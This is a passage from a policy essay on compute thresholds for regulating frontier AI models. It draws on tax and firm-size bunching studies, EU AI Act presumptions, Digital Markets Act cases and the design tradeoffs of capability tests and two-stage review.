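People also have to know about a line to respond to it. In *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods to Uncover the Impacts of the EITC on Earnings*, Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2012) found that the tendency of self-employed people to report the income that earns the largest Earned Income Tax Credit varied widely from area to area. They used this variation to measure local knowledge of the credit. Frontier AI developers employ lawyers to keep track of such laws, so they are unlikely to fail to respond to a line because they don't know about it.

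A notch, where the total burden jumps, gives people a stronger reason to stay below the line. Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem studied notches in Pakistan's income tax in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013), using about 4 million tax returns from 2006 to 2009. Each tax bracket applied a single rate to a person's whole income, so at 500,000 rupees, earning one more rupee raised a self-employed person's tax bill by 12,500. Someone earning slightly more than 500,000 could therefore have kept more money by earning exactly 500,000.

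Kleven and Waseem found sharp bunching below every notch. At four of the higher notches, the surplus of self-employed people who didn't report round incomes was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number expected in a single 500-rupee band. The most responsive people reduced their reported incomes by about 10 per cent.

But many people didn't respond. In the range just above each of these notches, where reporting less would have left people better off, Kleven and Waseem still found 51 to 86 per cent of the taxpayers they would have expected without the notch. They attribute this to frictions such as inattention, misunderstanding and the effort or expense of making a change. Researchers can use the share of people who stayed in that range to estimate how much bunching there would be without frictions. If they expect 1,000 people and find 700, only 30 per cent have responded, so they divide the observed bunching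 by 0.3. In Pakistan, the corrected figures were two to seven times the observed ones.

The share of taxpayers in these ranges fell slowly over the four years, especially among those who filed every year. A lack of bunching soon after a law takes effect is therefore weak evidence that people will keep ignoring the line.

### Forty-nine employees in France

A French employer that reached 50 workers had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, create a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and report its labour contracts to the government every month. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used the tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms spiked at 49 workers and dropped sharply at 50. Twelve per cent of firms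 with 49 workers had the same number the next year, compared with 4 per cent of firms with 47.

Garicano and colleagues used a regular pattern in firm sizes, called a power law, to estimate what the law cost. In their main estimate, the number of firms with n workers is proportional to n^−1.8, so for every 100 firms with 49 workers there should be about 29 with 98. The pattern continues above the line, but with about 9 per cent fewer firms at each size than the curve below the line would predict. From the spike, the gap after it and this lasting drop, they inferred that the duties cost a firm about as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

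That percentage depends on how much output a firm gains by growing. The main estimate assumes that a firm that doubles its workforce produces 74 per cent more. If it produced only 41 per cent more, the implied tax would be 5.9 per cent, and if it produced 87 per cent more, the tax would be 0.7 per cent.

The best-known result is that the regulations cost France 3.4 per cent of GDP. For this estimate, Garicano and colleagues assume that the minimum wage and strong unions keep wages from falling enough to offset the cost, so about 140,000 jobs disappear. They set the fall in wages at 70 per cent of what it would be if wages were fully flexible, a figure they chose to match the difference in long-run unemployment between France and the United States. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3 per cent of GDP.

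Almost all of that 1.3 per cent is what firms spend on complying with the law. Lost output from firms being the wrong size accounts for only 0.02 per cent of GDP. The estimate treats compliance spending as waste, partly because wages aren't lower above the line, as they might be if workers valued the extra protection enough to accept less pay. It leaves out wider benefits, such as lower public healthcare costs if the safety committees prevent accidents.

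The 3.4 per cent is therefore mainly an estimate of what the duties cost in a rigid labour market, not of how much France loses by starting them at 50 workers rather than somewhere else. If the same duties applied to every firm, none would bunch, but more would have to pay for compliance. Clear bunching can also occur when losses are small. Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) found it among self-employed Norwegians at a tax kink, but concluded that the tax's effect on people's behaviour caused little economic waste.

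*Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) models the French law differently, with a one-off cost when a firm first reaches 50 workers and a recurring cost on its payroll. Garicano and colleagues doubt that a one-off cost alone explains the pattern, because firms that had already passed 50 in the previous five years still clustered at 49. AI laws impose both types of cost, since writing a first safety framework is a one-off expense but a developer may have to pay for an audit every year. If most of the cost came at the start, a developer that had already crossed the line would have little reason to keep its next model below it.

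### Staying small or only appearing small

Many of the firms that reported 49 employees may have had more. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, compared the sizes employers declared for tax purposes with sizes reconstructed from individual workers' social security records. The spike at 49 and the lasting drop above it appeared only in the declared sizes. They concluded that a large share of employers manipulated their declared size.

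Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and thought it was minor. Employers who lied risked heavy fines and prison, and the government had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more workers. They also found signs of a real response. Just below the line, firms invested more per worker, and annual hours per worker were about 1,710 rather than the expected 1,650 or so. Their estimate depended mostly on the lasting drop, so it also held up when they used other employment records, where the spike was less clear.

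The findings of Askenazy and colleagues weaken that last defence, because the drop disappeared from their reconstructed figures too. The longer hours are still evidence that some firms did avoid hiring. But an estimate of economic loss based on declared sizes is probably too high if many of the workers missing from those declarations were actually employed.

Another chapter of Waseem's thesis shows how the design of a law can help researchers distinguish real changes from false reports. Pakistani companies owed the larger of 35 per cent of profits and 0.5 per cent of sales. The two taxes were equal when profit was about 1.43 per cent of sales. A company with a higher profit rate could save 35 rupees by inventing 100 rupees of costs, but once its reported profit fell to 1.43 per cent of sales, inventing more costs saved it nothing.

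Many companies reported profits very close to that rate. A group of newer, smaller companies paid a profit tax of 20 per cent, which moved their line to 2.5 per cent of sales, and they bunched there instead. Changes in real production can't explain much of this bunching, because crossing the line changed a company's gain from extra sales by only half a per cent. In Waseem's model, the effect on the profit rate is about (0.005² / 0.35) times the responsiveness of output to that gain. To move the profit rate by one percentage point, output would have to rise by about 140 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in the gain. That is implausible, so the companies must mostly have been misreporting.

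A firm that actually changes its behavior to stay under a line usually does more economic damage than one that files a false report. A French firm that turns away a good worker to stay under 50 employees loses output, while one that employs 55 people and declares 49 still has the output of all 55. But the false report is worse for the people the law protects, because those 55 workers go without the works council and safety committee they are owed.

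The same is true of a safety law. Training a smaller model usually reduces the danger somewhat. A developer that understates its compute still has the dangerous model but avoids the law's duties, and it leaves the regulator with false records. A developer can also find another way to make the model just as capable and truthfully report a low total. That leaves the public no safer than a false report would, and the regulator cannot punish the developer for lying.

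### Avoiding a compute threshold

A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could stay under the American threshold by using 9.9 × 10^25, or 17.5 per cent less. If efficiency triples each year, it could make up the difference in capability in about two months. A developer planning 10^27 operations would have to give up 90 per cent of its compute, and probably would not do that just to save a few million dollars a year on reports. Bunching below the line should therefore come mostly from developers whose planned runs are just above it, unless the duties become much heavier. Reducing those runs would also do little for safety, because the resulting models would be only slightly weaker.

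Dean Ball, who later proposed with Ramakrishnan that developers be regulated as companies, warned of less visible responses in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He argues that a compute line gives developers a reason to reorganise training. His main example is decentralised training, which spreads one training run over several data centres and could help someone hide its full scale from the government. If a rule required each data centre to identify only its largest customers, anyone who wanted to stay anonymous would also know how much computation to stay below.

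Ball's example concerns a threshold for each data centre's customers. The EU and American thresholds in force apply to a model's total compute, which is the same wherever the training takes place. Decentralised training would therefore not exempt a model from these laws, though it could make it harder to catch a developer who reports a false total. Ball says he isn't very worried about the leading companies doing this, and he doubts that the most extreme version will ever work. Developers also have other reasons to spread out their training, such as limited electricity at any one site. Ball accepts compute thresholds as a temporary way to get the largest developers to talk to the government, but not as a lasting basis for costly duties.

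*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines techniques that make a model more capable without adding much to its official training compute total, such as fine-tuning, building on an existing model and using more computation when the model answers. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that developers could use these techniques to avoid the law. They think lawmakers can repair the thresholds, and recommend counting each technique in some way.

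Fine-tuning is the simplest case. One paper, written when it was unclear whether Biden's executive order counted fine-tuning compute, recommended including it once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original training compute. By its estimate, fine-tuning began to have a statistically significant effect on performance at about that level. California's later law counts all fine-tuning by the developer, which removes any dispute about the percentage.

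For models built on other models, Pistillo and Villalobos would add an allowance for the compute the developer saved. The threshold would then track capability more closely but be harder to apply. Suppose a developer reports 3 × 10^25 operations. One expert might double that figure to account for the savings, which puts the model at 6 × 10^25, below the American threshold. Another might multiply it by five, which puts it at 1.5 × 10^26, above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that current estimates of such savings come from experiments designed for other purposes. A regulator would have to settle disputes over the allowance as well as check the developer's arithmetic.

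### The EU's one-third rule

Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 address the related problem of when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for the result. Under their indicative threshold, the company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original.

If the original model took 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train, the one-third line is 8 × 10^24. A company that modified the model with 9 × 10^24 operations would become the provider of the new model and take on the duties, even though it had used less than 10^25 operations itself and somebody else had done most of the training. A startup that fine-tuned the model with 10^22 operations, about 1/800 of the line, would not become a provider.

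A company may not know how much compute went into the original model, because many developers keep this secret. If the compute is unknown and the original model has systemic risk, the guidelines substitute one third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The 15 per cent that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed would be 3.6 × 10^24 operations in this example, less than half of the EU's figure. Their percentage determines what counts towards a model's total, while the EU's determines who is responsible for a modified model. But if fine-tuning can noticeably improve a model at 15 per cent, some important modifications will fall below one third. The EU's rule is also a notch, so a company planning a modification at 35 per cent has a reason to stop at 33.

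### Looking for bunching among AI models

Developers may already be stopping short of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, but public data can hardly show whether they are. Kleven and Waseem had millions of tax returns, while Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that only 77 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2026, and that 24 of those will also exceed 10^26. If the other 53 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between the two thresholds, about five would fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26. With five expected, chance alone would produce ten or more about 3 per cent of the time. Avoidance would therefore have to roughly double the number of models just below 10^26 before anyone could be fairly confident that it was happening.

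Even a doubling would be hard to see, because outsiders have to estimate the compute behind many models. If an estimate can be off by a factor of two either way, a model at 9 × 10^25 could appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26, so many models deliberately kept below the line would seem to be above it. When Garicano and colleagues added errors to firm size in their model, typical errors of about 65 per cent almost hid the effect of the French law on a graph.

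AI compute also lacks the smooth curve that firm sizes have. Firm sizes follow a similar pattern in many countries and years, but the compute used for AI models grows quickly, and a handful of companies decide how much most of the largest models use. A cluster below 10^26 might reflect a shortage of chips or the size of a popular data centre. Developers also planned some of the models now in use before the laws took effect, since the EU's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026.

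A regulator could do better by collecting exact totals from developers both above and somewhat below the threshold. It would also need to check those totals against independent records, as Askenazy and colleagues did with French employers' declarations.

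## Designs that combine a line with judgment

The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations is a rebuttable presumption, a rule that classifies a case by default but lets the party prove the classification wrong. Under the current text, given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any model above the threshold has them. The underlying test is therefore a standard, and the threshold determines who bears the burden of proof.

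A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power well before a large training run, according to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*), so a developer can give notice before the model exists. The developer may include arguments that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If these arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission rejects them and the model stays classified as a systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 52*).

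The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for designation, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, results on capability tests and the number of users. Under one criterion, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

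Rebuttal reduces overinclusion and designation reduces underinclusion, but rebuttal will probably work better. A developer whose harmless model is covered has to pay to comply, which gives it a strong reason to tell the Commission about the mistake. If a dangerous model is left out, its developer saves money by keeping quiet, so officials or scientists have to find the model themselves.

The design is almost as easy to administer as a bare threshold, as long as few developers contest their classification. The word "exceptionally" helps keep that number down. If the Commission exempted every model that seemed harmless, it would be treating compute as mere evidence of danger, which Schauer would call a rule of thumb rather than a rule.

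That restraint becomes harder to maintain as the threshold ages. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, high-impact capabilities are judged relative to the most advanced models, so a developer just above 10^25 can argue that its model is far behind. Kumar and Manning expected 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026. If the developers of 40 of them made this argument and were right, most of the models would qualify for the exception, and it would be simpler for the Commission to raise the threshold.

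The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Later that month, its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said questions about safety went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes additional questions that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer about their duties.

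The classification therefore already affects what the AI Office asks. Public sources don't make clear whether, by December 2026, any developer had tried to rebut the presumption or the Commission had designated a model below the threshold. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the Commission has not publicly named the companies it questioned. The Act requires a public list of models with systemic risk, but a model whose developer successfully rebutted the presumption would not appear on it.

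### TikTok, iMessage and Bing

The EU has more experience with a similar presumption in its Digital Markets Act, which began to apply in 2023. The Act places duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it either is worth at least €75 billion or has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover, and has for three years run a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Act lets the company argue that it is "exceptionally" not a gatekeeper, and its wording on this is very close to Article 52's.

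ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, tried this in 2023, arguing that its value came mostly from its business in China and that TikTok was a challenger to established platforms. The Commission rejected these arguments without a full investigation and designated the company in September. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in July 2024. It reasoned that ByteDance's worldwide value and TikTok's large European audience showed that the company had the means to make money from that audience. The court also rejected the claim that TikTok was still a challenger, because it had grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram in the EU.

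Apple and Microsoft were gatekeepers for other services, but Apple contested the classification of iMessage, and Microsoft contested that of Bing. The Commission found their arguments strong enough to investigate, and in February 2024, after about five months, it decided not to designate either service. Bing had enough users to meet the test, but Google handled about nine-tenths of European searches. TikTok met the same numerical test, so the Commission needed judgment to distinguish it from Bing.

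The Commission has also designated a service below the line. Apple's iPadOS, the operating system for its tablets, had too few ordinary users to trigger the presumption. The Commission designated it in April 2024 after finding that it had nearly enough ordinary users and eleven times the required number of business users.

The Digital Markets Act keeps the work manageable by letting officials quickly reject any argument that doesn't "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so they investigate only those that do. Article 52 of the AI Act has no such screening stage and sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

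AI developers also have a harder claim to prove than Microsoft, which could point to Bing's small share of searches. A developer may have to show that nobody can get dangerous help from its model. If testers make 100 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3 per cent, because 100 straight failures would happen about one time in 20 at that rate. Someone who could try a thousand times would then probably succeed.

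### Requiring two tests or either of two

A law can combine a compute threshold with a second test. Requiring models to meet both tests covers fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones, while requiring only one of the two has the opposite effect. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* shows that California's SB 1047 changed from requiring either test to requiring both. The bill's early capability test was an alternative to the compute threshold, which guarded against underinclusion, while its later cost test was an additional requirement, which guarded against overinclusion.

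Most American laws now add a revenue test before the heavier duties apply. In the earlier example, a threshold covers 15 dangerous and 15 harmless models. If revenue is unrelated to danger, a revenue test that exempts a third of the companies would exempt about five models of each kind. Exempting the harmless models would save $10 million, at $2 million per model. If missing a dangerous model costs the public $50 million, the test would also add $250 million in harm.

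A revenue test is therefore hard to justify as a way of finding dangerous models. Its defenders can argue instead that the duties would cost a small company far more than $2 million, perhaps by forcing it to close, and that large companies' models reach more people. The test costs little to administer because companies already keep accounts, though a developer near both thresholds has to track its revenue as well as its compute.

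### Powers to change the number

A threshold that officials can update may suffer less from both errors than one fixed for years. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU's threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, which it can adopt without a new law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and they can extend that period by another three.

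The Commission has been slow to use this power. Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at MLex, reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism, although Article 52 already contained one. In February 2026 the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. The text in force at the end of July 2026 kept 10^25, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the number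 as "currently under review".

The Act gives conflicting grounds for adjusting its threshold. A threshold meant to represent a fixed level of capability should come down as algorithms and hardware improve, but one meant to follow the most advanced models, as Recital 111 implies, should go up. France and Germany's wish to help local companies is a third consideration, unrelated to either aim.

California gives its officials less power. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommended changes to the legislature. Only the legislature can change the threshold. Developers will have plenty of warning before any change, but a wrong threshold could stay in place for as long as legislators are busy or divided.

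An American federal agency with the power to set the number would also need time. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that an agency usually has to publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them, which can take from several months to several years. A White House review of an economically significant rule typically adds several more months. If the process takes 18 months and efficiency triples each year, a threshold that matched some dangerous capability when proposed would be about five times too high when it took effect.

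Agencies can skip some of these steps for good cause, and Congress can set shorter deadlines. Congress would also need to grant the power explicitly. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a company could more easily challenge a threshold that rested on an implied power.

Being able to change a threshold doesn't help when the measure it uses no longer works. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of supercomputers that could perform more than a set number of operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon exceeded that limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and the controls were ineffective at best for several years. SB 1047 would have had a similar limitation, since a state agency could have reset its compute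 threshold from 2027 but not its $100 million cost test.

Every update also reduces the predictability that justified a bright line. A developer that ordered chips for a run of 8 × 10^25 operations because the threshold was 10^26 would object if officials lowered it to 5 × 10^25 a month before training began. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by announcing each change a year ahead or exempting runs that have already started, but either choice leaves the old number in place for longer.

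### Lines that follow the leading models

Legislators can avoid some of these revisions by tying the threshold to the compute used in the largest training run so far. Setting it at one tenth of that amount would address Sacks's complaint about 10^25.

Suppose a relative threshold is set at one-tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. If that model took 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 would be covered. If another company then trained a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and the smaller model would no longer be covered, even though it could still help someone build a weapon just as much as before. When a law aims to prevent a fixed kind of harm, a relative threshold therefore reduces overinclusion but increases underinclusion.

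Developers would also need to know how much compute their rivals had used, which most companies keep secret. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish a single threshold each January for that year. Companies could check their training runs against it as easily as against a fixed threshold, but they couldn't plan a run two years ahead with much confidence.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses another way to follow the frontier, which is to regulate models that officials don't yet understand. American chemicals law works somewhat like this. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of the substances that companies have made in the United States, and any substance not on it counts as new and faces extra controls. An AI regulator could similarly drop a type of model from its frontier category after studying it enough. This would spare developers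 whose models had proved harmless, but "well understood" is a standard that somebody would have to apply to each type of model. A model that officials understood well but knew to be dangerous would need a separate rule.

### Duties that grow in steps

The EU's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language. Its developer then has to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The heavier duties for systemic risk begin at 10^25 operations, a hundred times as many.

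Phasing in duties across several lines may not reduce the number of misclassified models, but it makes each mistake near a line less expensive. Suppose a law's duties cost a developer $5 million a year and all begin at 10^26. A legislature could instead impose duties costing $1 million at 10^25, another $1.5 million at 3 × 10^25 and the remaining $2.5 million at 10^26. The developer of a harmless model just above the top line would still pay the full $5 million, but crossing that line would add only $2.5 million.

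The drawback is that many more companies have to count their operations carefully. A developer at 2.9 × 10^25 operations could use a rough estimate under the single line but not under the graduated law. The two lower steps also cover models that the single line would have ignored, so the design suits duties that are easy to fulfil. Requiring outside audits at every step would have imposed expensive duties on many more harmless models.

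### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating large developers as companies once they spend, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A regulator could then examine how each company protects its secrets, uses unreleased models internally and investigates incidents, whichever model is involved.

A company-based law reduces the kind of underinclusion that GPT-5 illustrated, because it would have covered both GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. The regulator also doesn't have to decide whether a fine-tuned model is a new one, or how to count the compute in a system made of several models.

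However, a company-based law misses a small developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply, even if officials know about the model. It can also cover a large company that makes only harmless products, such as a carmaker that spends $1.2 billion a year on driver-assistance software. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that officials would need to examine only a handful of companies and could quickly see which posed little risk. Their case for discretion is strongest where there are few companies, as Kaplow's break-even formula would predict.

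Spending is cheap to check once the law has defined it, since large companies already employ auditors. But to define it, drafters have to decide whether a new data centre counts as research, and how to treat a company that spends $700 million itself and $500 million through a joint venture. ByteDance had a similar dispute with the EU over its Chinese business. The EU had decided to count the value of the whole group, but ByteDance thought the EU should look mainly at Europe.

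A legislature could combine the two approaches by covering every model that a large company develops and any model above a compute threshold, whoever develops it. This would miss fewer dangerous models than either test alone, but it would also cover more harmless ones.

### Capability triggers

A law can avoid proxies for capability by testing capability directly. The general definition in Executive Order 14110 did this by covering models that showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples included helping non-experts to make weapons and enabling powerful cyberattacks. The definition applied even if the developer had added safeguards against misuse by users.

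A capability trigger doesn't go out of date when developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute, so it should reduce underinclusion. It can also exempt a large model that can't do anything dangerous. But capability tests come too late to trigger duties that should protect the model during training.

The trigger still has to be either a rule or a standard. "High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" is a standard, and two evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether it has been met. If it is replaced with a rule, such as "a score of at least 60 per cent on this biology test", critics can ask why the cutoff isn't 59.

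Test scores are also less exact than compute measurements. If a model would answer 57 per cent of all such questions correctly, luck in the choice of questions would push its score on a 200-question test to 60 per cent or more about one time in five. With 2,000 questions this would happen less than one time in 200, but somebody would have to write 1,800 more questions and keep them out of the training data. A developer could also test the model with several prompts and report the lowest score, unless the law specified the procedure or required an outside evaluator.

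### Screening first and reviewing second

Because capability tests are expensive, a law can use compute to decide which models need them. In the earlier example of 200 hypothetical models, 20 are dangerous. A fairly low compute threshold covers 60 of the 200, including 19 of the dangerous ones. Reviewers examine only those 60, at $1 million each, and misjudge 10 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones.

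On average, the reviewers correctly identify 17.1 dangerous models and wrongly cover 4.1 of the 41 harmless ones. The threshold costs $1 million to run, the reviews cost $60 million and the needless duties waste $8.2 million. The law misses 2.9 dangerous models, one because it is below the threshold and 1.9 because the reviewers are wrong. If L is again the harm from missing one dangerous model, the total cost is $69.2 million + 2.9L.

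With L at $50 million, the two-stage design costs about $214 million, compared with $281 million for the single threshold in the earlier comparison and $336 million for reviewing all 200 models. Full review requires 140 more reviews than the two-stage design and finds about one more dangerous model, so it is cheaper only if L exceeds about $185 million.

But the government could use the lower threshold without reviewers and apply the law's duties to all 60 models. The next table includes that option and compares a light duty with a heavy one, using the same assumptions as before. Under the light duty, covering a harmless model wastes $2 million and L is $50 million. Under the heavy duty, those figures are $20 million and $100 million.

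| Design | Total cost with a light duty | Total cost with a heavy duty |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold alone | $281 million | $801 million |
| Lower threshold alone, with duties for all 60 models | $133 million | $921 million |
| Lower threshold, then review of those 60 | $214 million | $433 million |
| Review of all 200 models | $336 million | $760 million |

For a light duty, review costs more than it saves. The reviewers spend $60 million and release 1.9 dangerous models from the duty, at a cost of $95 million, to spare developers of harmless models about $74 million in reports. For a heavy duty, review spares those developers $738 million, far more than the $155 million cost of the reviews and their mistakes. With L at $50 million, reviewing the 60 models is worthwhile once wrongly covering a harmless model wastes more than about $4.2 million.

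A legislature could therefore require reports from all 60 developers and reserve the heavy duties for models that fail a review, much as Heim and Koessler recommend. By the same reasoning, letting developers rebut the EU's presumption may not be worth officials' time if classification only requires them to file reports, but it is valuable if classification delays a product for months.

The result depends on a threshold low enough to catch nearly every dangerous model, because reviewers never see the models below it. If developers became more efficient, the 60 models above the same threshold might include only 15 of the 20 dangerous ones. With the light duty, the two-stage design would then cost $395 million, more than reviewing every model. A law of this kind still needs the power to update the threshold, and probably also a power like the Commission's to designate a model below it.

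### Would prediction technology make the choice unnecessary?

Law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argued in "The Death of Rules and Standards" (2017) that technology will remove the need to choose between rules and standards. A legislature would state only a goal, such as fewer road deaths without too much delay. Software would predict which conduct best served that goal in each situation and send people precise instructions, called microdirectives. A driver's dashboard might show a speed limit of 71 on a dry morning and 48 in evening fog. The driver would know exactly what the law required, as with a rule, and the limit would suit the conditions, as with a standard.

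Their argument fits Kaplow's economics. If prediction makes both research and individual decisions cheap, lawmakers can have both detail and certainty. In the example with 200 models, suppose software could review each model for $10,000 instead of $1 million. With the light duty and the same 10 per cent error rate, reviewing every model would cost $138 million, only slightly more than the lower threshold alone. If the error rate also fell to 5 per cent, the total would be $70 million, less than with any threshold in the example.

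The software would need data to learn from. Road authorities have records of millions of crashes, so a system could learn how fog and speed combine to cause them, whereas there have been no AI catastrophes to study. A regulator could train the software on human reviewers' verdicts instead, but it would tend to repeat the reviewers' mistakes, and its speed and consistency would make those mistakes harder to notice.

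Someone would also have to state the goal precisely enough to program. A system that sets a speed limit for every road and hour needs a figure for how many hours of delay are worth one life. Legislators often write "reasonable" because they can't agree on such a number. They would have to settle the disagreement openly or leave the choice to the unelected engineers who built the system.

Instructions that suit a driver may not suit a developer, because a driver needs to know the limit only on reaching the road, while a developer commits money to a training run months in advance. If the software changed its instructions whenever researchers discovered a new risk, the developer would lose much of the predictability that a compute threshold provides. An instruction would also be hard to contest in court if nobody could explain how the software produced it. Drivers in Montana had a similar difficulty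 when patrolmen couldn't say what speed was too fast.

Even simple rules are difficult to turn into software. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers separately automated the enforcement of speed limits. Given the same driving data, the programs issued tickets that differed significantly in number and type. Each programmer had made choices that the written law left open, perhaps including whether two minutes of speeding counted as one violation or several.

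Software may handle standards better than this suggests. Nay tested language models on thousands of questions from American court opinions about fiduciary duty, the standard that requires people such as financial advisers to put their clients' interests first. A model from 2020 answered 27 per cent correctly, and OpenAI's latest model at the time answered 78 per cent. Those results are nearly four years old, and current models would probably do much better. But Nay could mark the answers because judges had already decided the cases, and no comparable decisions exist about which AI models are dangerous.
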